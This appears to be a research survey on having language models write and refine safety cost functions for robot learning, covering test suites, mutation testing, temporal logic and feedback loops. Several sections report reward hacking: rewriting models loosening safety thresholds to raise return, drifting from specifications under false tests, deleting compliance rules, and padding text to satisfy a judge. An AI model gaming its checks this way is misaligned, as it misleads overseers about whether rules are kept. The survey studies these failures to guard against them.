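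Experiments show that combining reward models can help. Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble of five to choose among candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and 90% for one whose members were initially trained separately. The gain depended on how different the members were. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors.

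The ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five undesirable patterns that all the members rewarded. For instance, language models trained on an ensemble wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Their summaries of online posts also doubled in length. The researchers suggest that training leads to answers very different from the data the reward models learned from, and that every member makes the same mistake on some of these answers.

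*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with an ensemble of language-model evaluators on school mathematics problems. The ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training its scores kept rising while true accuracy fell.

These experiments don't settle which voting rule suits a prohibition. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than other ways of combining scores. Taking the lowest score is the nearest equivalent to flagging whenever at least one candidate votes to. But they measured the quality of the answers, and for a prohibition a small loss of quality may be worth accepting to avoid violations.

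The best rule also depends on which programs share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depended on whether most judges failed together or only a small group did. They recommend choosing between methods with a small set of trusted examples. When they tried this with 100 labelled examples on each of eight sets of factual claims, the procedure chose a simple majority every time. A majority may not suit cost functions, as the route example shows, but the two labels that single out C would also determine how many votes to require. Only C and D vote against a violation at 0.2 m, and only D votes against a permitted state at 0.45 m, so the rule must require two votes, which gives the detour.

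## Which tests can be drawn from the rule itself?

The two labels that single out candidate C in the hazard example can come from the rule itself instead of a recording. Anyone who has read "stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard" can place a hazard 0.2 m from a simulated robot and know that this state violates the rule. Each state stored with its correct label is an ordinary software test. A suite of these tests can check every candidate in seconds, before anyone trains a policy.

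### Where the expected answer comes from

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a reliable one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. It sorts the oracles by what could be cited to justify a verdict, such as a written specification, the existing code, a second implementation, a person or the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the studies used no specification.

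When violations are not labelled, most of these sources are missing or doubtful. There is no trusted second implementation, and other candidates from the same language model are a poor substitute. Cardenoso and Caarls automatically test whether reward code runs and returns the right type of output, but such tests would not reject any of the four hazard candidates. The remaining sources are the text of the rule and the people who can explain it.

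The code under test is the worst source of tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. A model that sees candidate B's code might write a test that treats 0.2 m as permitted. The prompt for writing tests should therefore include the rule and a description of the scene, but no candidate's code.

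Even with the rule's text, it can be hard to work out the right answer for an arbitrary input. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes this problem in software that applies medical rules, where it is unclear whether a rule should pass, fail, give a warning or not apply on a randomly generated input. It is easier for the tester to choose the answer first and then build an input to match.

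### Three kinds of test for the 0.3 m rule

*Constructed states* are clear cases with a known answer, such as a hazard at 0.05 m, which is a violation, or one at 2 m, which is not. It is best to place the objects in the simulator and use it to calculate the sensor readings, because a language model that converts the distances itself may repeat the mistake that ruined candidate A.

*Boundary cases* lie just on either side of the limit. A hazard at 0.29 m gives a lidar reading of about 0.903, and one at 0.31 m gives about 0.897. If a program depends only on a distance threshold and gets both cases right, its threshold must be between 0.29 m and 0.31 m.

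A test at exactly 0.3 m is less useful. The rule permits that distance, but candidate C flags it because floating-point arithmetic evaluates 3.0 × (1.0 − 0.9) as slightly less than 0.3. The test would therefore reject the correct program over a rounding error that has no practical importance.

*Metamorphic relations* describe how the output should change when the input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials: if it returns r for n, it must return r · (n + 1) for n + 1. The tester doesn't need to know whether r itself is correct. In the notation of *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned policies, a relation for a program P has the form

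r_i(x, y) ⟹ r_o(P(x), P(y))

where r_i relates two inputs and r_o relates their outputs. The hazard rule gives two such relations for a cost function c:

- If y is the same scene as x with a hazard moved nearer, then c(y) ≥ c(x).
- If y is the same scene as x rotated around the robot, then c(y) = c(x).

Both tests can be run on any recorded state, labelled or not. The first would also catch errors like Eureka's backwards penalty for spinning an object, if the relation were "spinning faster must never lower the cost".

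Other groups have derived relations from written rules. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), AutoMT turns traffic laws into relations for testing self-driving cars. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses relations to test tax software that language models write from statutes, because the correct tax for a given case is often unknown.

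The table shows which tests the four hazard candidates pass.

| Test | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at 0.05 m | Violation | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hazard at 0.29 m | Violation | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Hazard at 0.31 m | Permitted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Hazard at 2 m | Permitted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving a hazard nearer | Cost never falls | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
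| Rotating the scene | Cost stays the same | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Candidate A always returns 0, so it passes both relations, as it would any relation that only requires one cost to equal another or to be at least as large. The same loophole appears in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where a language model learned to write programs that satisfy a formal verifier. One task's specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program could pass without solving the task.

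A suite therefore needs states that every correct program must flag. Relations between states can then generate more tests from each one. If a hazard at 0.29 m is a violation, so is one at 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 m, in any of the sixteen sensor directions. One label gives 64 tests this way, and A fails all of them.

### Planting faults to test the suite

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires a useful test suite to accept the correct program and expose plausible wrong ones. *Mutation testing* measures how well a suite exposes wrong programs. The tester makes copies of a program, called *mutants*, and plants one fault in each. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

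The table shows five mutants of a correct program for the longer rule "stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard and do not touch a vase". The hazards in the clear and boundary cases are all straight ahead of the robot, and the vase test has no hazard within range.

| Planted fault | Clear cases (0.05 m, 2 m) | Boundary cases (0.29 m, 0.31 m) | Relations | Touching a vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit, so no hazard counts | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
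| Limit of 0.1 m | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Reversed inequality | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Dropped vase clause | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Only the front sensor checked | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The boundary cases alone score 3 out of 5. With the relations and the vase test they score 5 out of 5, and the clear cases add nothing. Every test about hazards misses the dropped clause, so the table shows which tests to write next. A good minimum is one violation for each clause of the rule.

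Mutation testing needs a starting program that passes the whole suite. When no candidate does, someone has to decide whether the suite or the candidates are wrong.

Even if a suite catches 90% of planted faults, a program that passes it may miss more than 10% of real violations. The score counts all faults equally, though some matter far more than others. A program with a limit of 0.295 m passes both boundary tests and lets the robot come 5 mm too close. A program without the vase clause passes every test that has no vase, but may let the robot hit every vase it meets. The score also leaves out misreadings that nobody thought to plant, such as measuring from the hazard's centre when the author meant its edge.

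*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compared mutation scores with the detection of real bugs. Eleven language models, some in two settings, wrote tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Across the 13 configurations, average mutation score and the share of bugs detected correlated at 0.86, but the correlation was weak among suites from any one model. The score can therefore help in choosing a model to write tests, but it is of little use in choosing among that model's suites.

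The models in this comparison worked from the corrected code. Zhao and colleagues consider mutation scores meaningless when the code shown to the model may already contain the bug, because the method requires every test to pass first, which removes the tests that expose the bug.

### How well do language models write tests?

The main difficulty in writing a test is usually getting the expected output right. *Nexus* (2025) reports a study in which the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests from plain-language descriptions of programming problems from seven sets. In six of the sets, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a reasonable input but the wrong expected output.

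In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) studied a setting closer to a written prohibition. They gave five language models a requirement in ordinary language, without source code or examples, and had each model write a program to supply the expected answers. Average accuracy, measured against their own reading of the requirement, ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. No model fully solved a task that involved counting digits to choose a number format. The study covered only ten bugs from one project, and stronger models are now available.

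Even 89% accuracy in the expected answers would be too low for a test suite that nobody checks. If each expected answer were right 89% of the time, independently of the others, all the answers in a suite of 20 tests would be right only about one time in ten. The other nine times, a correct cost function would fail at least one test.

Choosing the candidate that passes the most tests, as CodeT's scoring partly does, tolerates some wrong answers. But *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this can fail when the tests are inaccurate, the problem is ambiguous or the output is binary. A cost function that returns 0 or 1 has only one possible wrong answer for each state, so a program and a test that are both wrong about a state always agree.

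Language models also tend to choose ordinary inputs when they write tests. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, analysed 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote for complex Java functions. Where a negative number was a relevant input, the tests included one only 23.8% of the time. The figures were 34.8% for missing values and 38.8% for empty ones, compared with over 93% for true-or-false inputs. A request for tests of a hazard rule should therefore name the equivalent cases, which might be an empty room, a robot on top of a hazard and a scene with several hazards.

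Feedback about surviving mutants can improve the tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small Java problems with this method.

The most practical approach is probably to have the model propose scenes and a person check the answers. A person can check a line such as "hazard at 0.29 m, violation" in a few seconds, without knowing anything about lidar or reinforcement learning.

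### STPR: prohibitions as Python functions

*Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) describes STPR, a system that uses a language model to turn instructions about what not to do into Python functions. The model receives the prohibition, a description of the surroundings and a function header, and writes a function that checks whether a given point in space is forbidden. STPR then fills the forbidden region with sampled points, which a standard path-planning algorithm treats as obstacles.

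Seffo and colleagues tested four prohibitions in a simulated house, with Llama-3.1-70B as the main model. They ran each task ten times with each of two planners. A run succeeded if STPR returned a valid path or correctly reported that none existed.

| Prohibition | Does a permitted path exist? | Success with STPR | Success without the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | No | 100% | 0% |
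| Avoid a hidden hole | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Keep out of the kitchen when an animal is there | No | 100% | 0% |
| Avoid the heat of a fireplace | Yes | 100% | 0% |

These are good results for complete plans, but they are weaker evidence about the functions, which Seffo and colleagues judged by the paths they produced. In the camera and kitchen tasks, a function that forbade the whole house would also have scored 100%. The hole and fireplace tasks are stricter, because the direct route breaks the rule and the robot must still reach its goal. Even there, a forbidden region somewhat too small or too large could have led to an acceptable path. The 100% is a success rate for four journeys, and the share of points the functions classify correctly is unknown.

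Ten runs also provide less evidence than they seem to, because Seffo and colleagues found that a model either worked every time or never did. The smallest model they tried, Llama-3.1-1B, failed in every scenario.

The fireplace prompt supplied the position, heat intensity, rate of dissipation and safe limits, and specified a hemispherical model of the heat. The language model therefore had to write the geometry but not work out any of the numbers. The prompt gave both a heat limit and a distance limit without explaining how to combine them, so anyone writing a boundary test would have had to ask whether a cool spot within the distance limit was forbidden.

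A correct cost function can still fail in use. When Seffo and colleagues reduced the sampled points from 1,000 to 100, the planner returned invalid paths in the camera and fireplace tasks because it could find paths that passed between the points. A test suite should therefore test the cost function as the learning algorithm receives it, after any sampling or rescaling.

### Comparing candidates in temporal logic

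For rules about sequences of events, there is a stricter way to compare candidates. *Linear temporal logic* describes what must hold over time. In this logic, G means "from now on, at every step" and X means "at the next step". Two attempts to express "do not drive after drinking wine" might be:

G(wine → G ¬drive)

G(wine → X ¬drive)

Suppose one formula bans driving at every step after drinking wine, and a second bans it only at the next step. Software can check whether two such formulas are equivalent and, if not, produce a sequence that satisfies only one of them. In this case, "drink, wait, drive" violates the first formula and satisfies the second. The check covers every possible sequence, and a person reading the example can immediately say which formula is right.

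However, the formulas must use the same basic terms. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language-model judge instead of a formal check, partly because its systems name terms after words in each request, so two correct formulas may use different names for the same event. Fixing the list of terms before generating candidates would avoid this mismatch.

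Formal comparison also can't show whether a term such as "near" matches what the sensors measure. Candidates A, B, C and D all express the formula G ¬near and differ only in which sensor readings count as near. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that existing translation systems handled the logic almost perfectly but did poorly at connecting its terms to a particular environment.

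*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that, on translation tasks that depend on context, 93.7% of its system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. For the best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, 15.4% had the intended meaning. Automatic checks confirmed that 86.2% of the system's formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. At least 58% of the system's formulas therefore passed these checks but had the wrong meaning.

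*LTLGuard* (2026), which works with small models, raised Mistral-7B's share of correct translations from 7.1% to 40.0% at best. Current large models may do much better, but these results give no reason to trust a formula just because it passes a syntax check.

### What a suite misses

Some rules are too vague to supply a boundary case. "Keep a safe distance from people", for example, gives no limit. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that it is unreasonable to assume a single correct oracle for a system, because different engineers or users may expect different things. Vague rules can still be tested with relations between cases. For example, moving nearer to a person should never lower the cost, whatever the safe distance is. Trying to write a boundary case can also show that a rule that looks precise is vague, for instance because it doesn't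 specify whether to measure distance from a hazard's centre or its edge.

Other errors come from quantities missing from the observation, such as the walking robot's speed between time steps in the tests by Xue and colleagues. If a permitted state and a violation give identical readings, every cost function will get one of them wrong. Tests built as complete simulator scenes can reveal this problem because two scenes can have the same readings but opposite expected answers, whereas a suite of sensor readings can't, because it has only one expected answer for each reading. The remedy is a better sensor or a deliberate safety margin.

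A suite also contains only states that somebody thought of. Suppose a candidate treats any lidar reading above 0.99 as a sensor failure and ignores it. It passes the clear case at 0.05 m, where the reading is 0.983, and both boundary cases. It would break the first relation only if a test moved the hazard nearer than 0.03 m. With a budget of 25, a robot whose goal lay on a hazard could cross the flagged ring in a few steps and then stay inside it at no further cost.

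### Searching for the missing states

An *adversarial policy*, an agent rewarded for exposing a fault instead of completing the task, can look for such states automatically. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies this idea to reward models for language-model answers. Without further labels, the adversary learns to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Requiring a very low score excludes answers that all the models rate highly but to different degrees.

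For two cost functions c_j and c_k, the adversary's reward at each step could be

1 if c_j(s) > 0 and c_k(s) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

With C as c_j and B as c_k, the adversary would learn to stay between 0.1 m and 0.3 m from a hazard. With C and the candidate that ignores high readings, it would drive onto the hazard. A person then uses the rule to label each state and adds it to the suite. Cross-scoring also finds disagreements, but only in states that help with the task. An adversary searches for them directly, and the robot can reach every state it finds.

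The reward can also come from a metamorphic relation. The adversary would earn 1 whenever it reached a state where moving a hazard nearer cleared the flag. This reward requires only one candidate, but it would never expose A.

Researchers already use similar searches to test controllers. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) looks for situations in which a ship's controller breaks a formally specified rule, then adds them to its training. *Dynasto* (2026) trains one simulated car to cause collisions with another, then replays its actions from different starting positions to find more failures. It counts only collisions that meet a logical definition of a valid failure. Both projects test a controller against a specification that is assumed to be correct. Their results therefore don't show how many faulty cost functions an adversary would expose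 in a cost search, where the specification itself is in doubt.

Validity would also matter in a cost search. An adversary might find that two candidates disagree when the robot is upside down, which may never happen in normal use. Adding some task reward to the adversary's reward would direct the search towards disagreements that a trained policy might exploit. This change would not help find an error that all the candidates share. If none of them includes the vase clause, the adversary gets no reward for touching a vase, but they would all fail a single test written from that clause.

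## What feedback should the rewriting model receive?

When a test exposes a fault in a cost function, a Eureka-style loop gives the language model feedback and prompts it to repair the fault. If the feedback includes task return, the model can raise the return by weakening the cost function, which would undo the repairs that the tests led to.

*Selection* picks among existing programs, whereas *refinement* creates new ones. Suppose one in every 1,000 programs a language model writes never flags anything. A batch of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing such a program, so selection will rarely have the chance to pick one. Refinement changes the prompt, and therefore how often the model writes each kind of program. If the feedback favors permissive code, a mistake that was rare in the first batch may be common by the fifth.

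Refinement also passes mistakes on. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can be chosen for rewriting so often that its fault spreads through the whole population. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate agent reads each program's code and bars suspicious programs from further rewriting.

Refinement may not always be worth this risk. In Eureka's tests, two rounds of 16 programs beat a single batch of 32, but *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

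### One round of rewriting

In the earlier example of four routes past a hazard, any flagged route incurs a penalty of 12. The robot trained on candidate C, the correct program, takes the detour and earns 6. The language model then receives a summary showing this low return and a hazard cost that stayed high for much of training. The model could respond in several ways.

| Edit to C | New behaviour | Task return | Keeps the rule? |
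|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | 6 | Yes |
| Raise the lidar threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 | Closer pass | 8 | No |
| Cut the cost of a violation from 1 to 0.25 | Direct route | 10 | No |
| Charge nothing while the robot is moving towards the goal | Direct route | 10 | No |

With the higher threshold, the program flags only states within 0.15 m. The reduced penalty of 3 is too small to keep the robot off the direct route. None of the three edits in the table comes from a better reading of the rule, although they all look like ordinary engineering and resemble the changes that Ma and colleagues show in Eureka's reward code.

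The same summary could also lead to a correct edit. D's robot stands still and earns nothing, so the summary would again show a low return and a high cost, but this time loosening the limit from 0.6 m to 0.3 m would be right. The model can't distinguish the two cases from return and cost alone.

### In-context reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of failure *in-context reward hacking*. Feedback in the prompt leads a language model to exploit a flawed score, without any change to the model's weights. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) helped draw attention to the problem, and experiments show that it still occurs in later models.

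In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models programming problems and up to eight chances to revise their code. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. In 184 problems, the researchers had swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. They measured success with separate, correct tests that the model never saw.

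All six models tested got worse over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. For most of them, the largest drop came after the first piece of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved steadily on the unaltered problems but kept declining on the altered ones.

The models seldom cheated openly by writing the false answers into their code. For most of them, 40% to 70% of the errors were cases of "semantic drifting", in which the revised program broke the original specification or solved a different problem. The model had often concluded that it must have misread the question. (GPT-5 did the sorting, and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples.)

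For a cost function, this would mean the model reinterprets the rule to fit the feedback. The percentages don't carry over, because a false test gives the model a wrong answer explicitly, while a low return does so only indirectly. But the experiment also shows that withholding return is not enough if the tests are wrong, because a mistaken test rejects the correct program and then pushes the model towards misreading the rule.

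Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case closer to a written prohibition, in which a loop rewrote the instructions of an agent that checks contracts. A data-loading error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the loop counted this as a false alarm. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the measured score improved.

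In another loop, the rewriting model filled the agent's explanations with words that the judge tended to accept. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before. These incidents come from one author's production systems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

Training can make a model more prone to exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the resulting exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one family of models.

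Chen and colleagues saw a similar increase in a small model, Qwen3 8B, whose hacking errors rose from 229 to 855 after training for code. Adding false tests to the training data cut the number to 85 but slightly lowered the model's score on a separate benchmark. People who use a model through an API usually can't retrain it this way, so they have to control the feedback instead.

### When a comparison between candidates means something

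Feedback also depends on how capable the policy was when the loop measured it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied this for machine-written reward functions. RHyVE takes a few reward programs that already exist and tests whether a comparison between them is reliable yet:

1. It saves a checkpoint during training, which includes the policy, its estimates of future reward and the state of the optimiser.
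2. It makes one copy of the checkpoint for each reward program and trains each copy on its own program for a short time.
3. It scores every copy with the same task measure, such as success rate.
4. It repeats the comparison. A ranking counts as informative if the same program wins at least 75% of the repeats by a clear margin.

The copies share a starting point, so differences in their earlier training can't affect the ranking. If no ranking is informative, RHyVE uses a cautious default. If one reward ranks highest early and another reliably ranks highest later, RHyVE trains on the first and then switches to the second.

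The best reward changes as the policy improves. A robot arm that can't yet reach a cabinet door benefits from a reward for every bit of progress, because a reward for opening the door teaches it almost nothing until it sometimes succeeds. After that, rewarding it for opening the door works better.

In the cabinet-opening task, no ranking was informative at checkpoint 500, the earliest. At checkpoint 1000, the two longest of the four training periods gave informative rankings, and at checkpoint 1500, three of the four did. At checkpoint 2000, none did. Some competence therefore seems necessary for a useful comparison, but greater competence does not guarantee one.

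| Training on the cabinet task | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of RHyVE's comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Progress reward for 50 epochs, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |

The scores are averages over eight runs. Extra training accounts for much of the difference in peak success, and the gain over the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The improvement in final success is more convincing because extra training did not reproduce it.

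The same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of machine-written rewards, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. On a second task, every method reached the maximum score, and on a third almost nothing succeeded. The method also suits only small batches, whereas Eureka's contain 16 candidates. With three or five candidates, the comparisons always identified the best one on the cabinet task, but with ten they did so half the time.

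RHyVE's third step needs a trusted task measure, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. But Wu and colleagues' results are relevant to what feedback to give a model that rewrites cost code. A robot that can't yet get near a hazard produces the same flags under A, B, C and D, so flag rates from early training provide little information about any of them.

Waiting for a more capable policy makes the flags more informative but return more misleading. An unskilled robot gets about the same return under every candidate, while a skilled one gets more under A and B because it can use the routes they allow.

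### Why repeated checks prove less

If some violations are labelled, the search can check every new program against them, but each check weakens the evidence from later ones. Catching all 100 violations in an independent sample is good evidence of a low miss rate if only one program is ever tested. As more programs are tested, it becomes more likely that one of them passes by luck.

If K programs take the test, a program that catches all 100 has a miss rate of at most

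1 − (0.05 / K)^(1/100)

at 95% confidence. The formula divides the 5% risk of error equally among the K programs.

| Programs checked | Chance that at least one passes if every program misses 3% | Upper limit on the miss rate of a program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 54% | 5.6% |
| 80 | 98% | 7.1% |

The middle column assumes that the programs make independent errors, but the limits in the last column hold without that assumption. Lowering the limit for 80 programs back to 3% would take about 240 violations instead of 100.

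These limits also apply to rewriting, as long as the model is told only that its last program failed. More detailed feedback can weaken them. If the feedback also includes the number of missed violations, much as PROCO's messages include the figure that was out of range, the tenth program may depend on nine earlier numbers, each between 1 and 100. About 10^18 different programs could then have reached the test over ten rounds, and the limit rises from 5.2% to 36%. If the feedback includes the missed states, the model could write a program that lists them, and passing the test would not show whether the program catches any other violations. Both examples are worst cases.

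Statisticians have studied how to limit such information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*, a validation set that analysts can consult only through an algorithm that limits what its answers reveal about the set. They can use the training data freely. The guarantee relies on the same idea as the calculation above, that if a short record can describe everything an analyst has learned about the validation set, the analyst can have drawn only a limited number of conclusions from it.

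A reusable holdout's protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of its size. That paper proposes a newer method that releases only a yes or no. Competition organisers can use a related rule, the Ladder mechanism, which announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin.

Reuse also causes trouble in practice. Wahi tuned a language-model judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference scores 80% of the time. It matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 directories.

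### Six limits on the loop

The table lists six ways to restrict what the rewriting model receives or does. No published experiment has tested any of them on cost functions without violation labels, so the evidence comes from other kinds of search.

| Limit | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run safety tests first and compare return only among survivors | One prompt search, with no ungated comparison | A wrong test rejects correct code |
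| Withhold task return from the rewriting model | Reasoning only | Over-strict code may go uncorrected |
| Make each loosening edit cite the rule | Reasoning, with indirect support from code searches | Human checking, and a drift towards strictness |
| Log flags on a fixed set of states | One reported near-miss | Storage, and a recording that covers the right states |
| Keep a final audit set | Theory and measured gaps | Labels that the search can't use |
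| Stop early | Theory and a numerical example | Some real faults remain |

**Safety tests before return.** A candidate c_k scores −n if it fails any safety test, and J_R(π_k) otherwise. Suppose the suite contains violations at 0.05 m and 0.29 m and a permitted state at 2 m. Only C and D pass, and C wins because it has the higher return. Without the test at 0.29 m, B would also pass and would win. A high return therefore cannot make up for a failed test, but this scoring still favors candidates that gain return from violations the tests leave out.

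In *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) used this ordering to shorten the instructions of a merchant-facing agent at the delivery company DoorDash. Any version that broke a mandatory rule scored zero, and length mattered only when versions were equally accurate. The instructions shrank by 3.5% to 7.6% across three families of language model. On 196 held-out tasks, accuracy rose clearly for one family and did not change detectably for the other two. They did not report a search without the rule check, so the check's contribution is unknown.

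The order also matters for human and language-model reviewers. In Wahi's system, a failed mechanical check overrides a reviewer's approval. Over roughly fifty rounds of rewriting, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those changes had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The rewriting model would receive the rule, the description of the sensors, any error messages and the failed tests, but not the return. The loop would use return only to choose among finished programs. This removes the direct reason to weaken the rule in the traced example. Return would still have some influence on the rewriting, because the loop uses it to choose which program to rewrite. To remove that influence too, the loop would have to choose the program by its test results.

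The main drawback of withholding return from the model is that return can expose over-strict code. If no test covers the range from 0.3 m to 0.6 m, D passes every check even though its robot stands still, and the model gets no feedback that anything needs to change. A person who sees the low return can find the state in which the robot gives up, decide from the rule whether that state is permitted, and add it to the test suite. The model is then told that the rule permits a hazard at 0.45 m, rather than that the return was 0. This takes a person's time and delays each such correction.

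The model should have to justify any edit that loosens a program, meaning one that lowers the cost of any state. The loop can detect such an edit by running the old and new versions on the same recording. It would then reject the edit unless the model quoted the words of the rule that permit the states whose cost fell. For the change from D to C, the model could quote "0.3 m", but nothing in the rule supports an exception for a robot moving towards its goal.

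Small edits are easier to check. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking became more frequent and more subtle when a language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited changes. But software must enforce the restriction. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the standard prompt did not mention the markers around the editable code, and the researchers discarded a late result after evolution altered code that was supposed to be locked.

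A language model can also produce a plausible quotation to support a bad edit, so a person has to read the reasons. If only loosening needs justification, the program will tend to become stricter each round. Requiring a citation for both kinds of edit would remove this bias but double the reading.

Suppose a log records the flagged states as a search moves from D to C, then to B, then to A. On the earlier recording of 10,000 states, the number of flags falls from 200 to 80, then 20, then 0. The totals don't show which step went wrong, but the log also lists the states that lost their flags. By labelling one of these states from each step, a person would find that the first loosening was right and the second was not.

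The comparison should include the first version as well as the previous one, because ten edits that each reduce the limit by 0.02 m would turn C into B without any single large change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about prompts, that capping the change in each round does not cap the total change.

The set of states must also stay the same between rounds. During the DoorDash search, one version dropped a rule about shop identifiers, and an accuracy check rejected it. A later version inherited the deletion but passed the check, because each round used a different batch of tasks and the new batch did not test the rule. The log takes few resources, but it cannot reveal a change that affects only states missing from it. It should therefore include the routes taken by policies trained on permissive candidates.

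A final audit set should consist of labelled states or episodes that play no part in writing or choosing the program or in deciding when to stop. With 100 violations in total, setting aside 50 leaves 50 for the search. A program that catches all 50 violations in the audit has a miss rate of up to 5.8%, compared with a worst-case limit of 36% after ten rounds of detailed feedback on all 100. If the program fails the audit and somebody repairs it in response, the next audit needs new labels because the old ones have influenced the program.

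Small audit sets give only rough answers, because with four to eight held-out cases, a single case moves the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. In Wahi's largest test, which used 81 cases for tuning and held out 19, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, which suggests a real improvement.

The simplest approach is to stop as soon as a program passes every safety test and its robot earns a minimum return set in advance. Further rounds could raise the return, but there would be no failed tests left to fix. A limit on the number of rounds ends the search if no program meets both conditions. Waiting for the return to level off is a poor substitute, because the robot may be breaking the safety rule long before then.

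Wahi's numerical example shows when stopping early can help. In one version, as a flawed score was used to choose the best of more and more samples, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68, then fell towards 0.10. In another version, the flawed score overrated a common output and the true reward fell from the start, so no later stopping point would have helped. A cost search that starts with the correct program and rewrites it to increase return is in the same situation as the second version.
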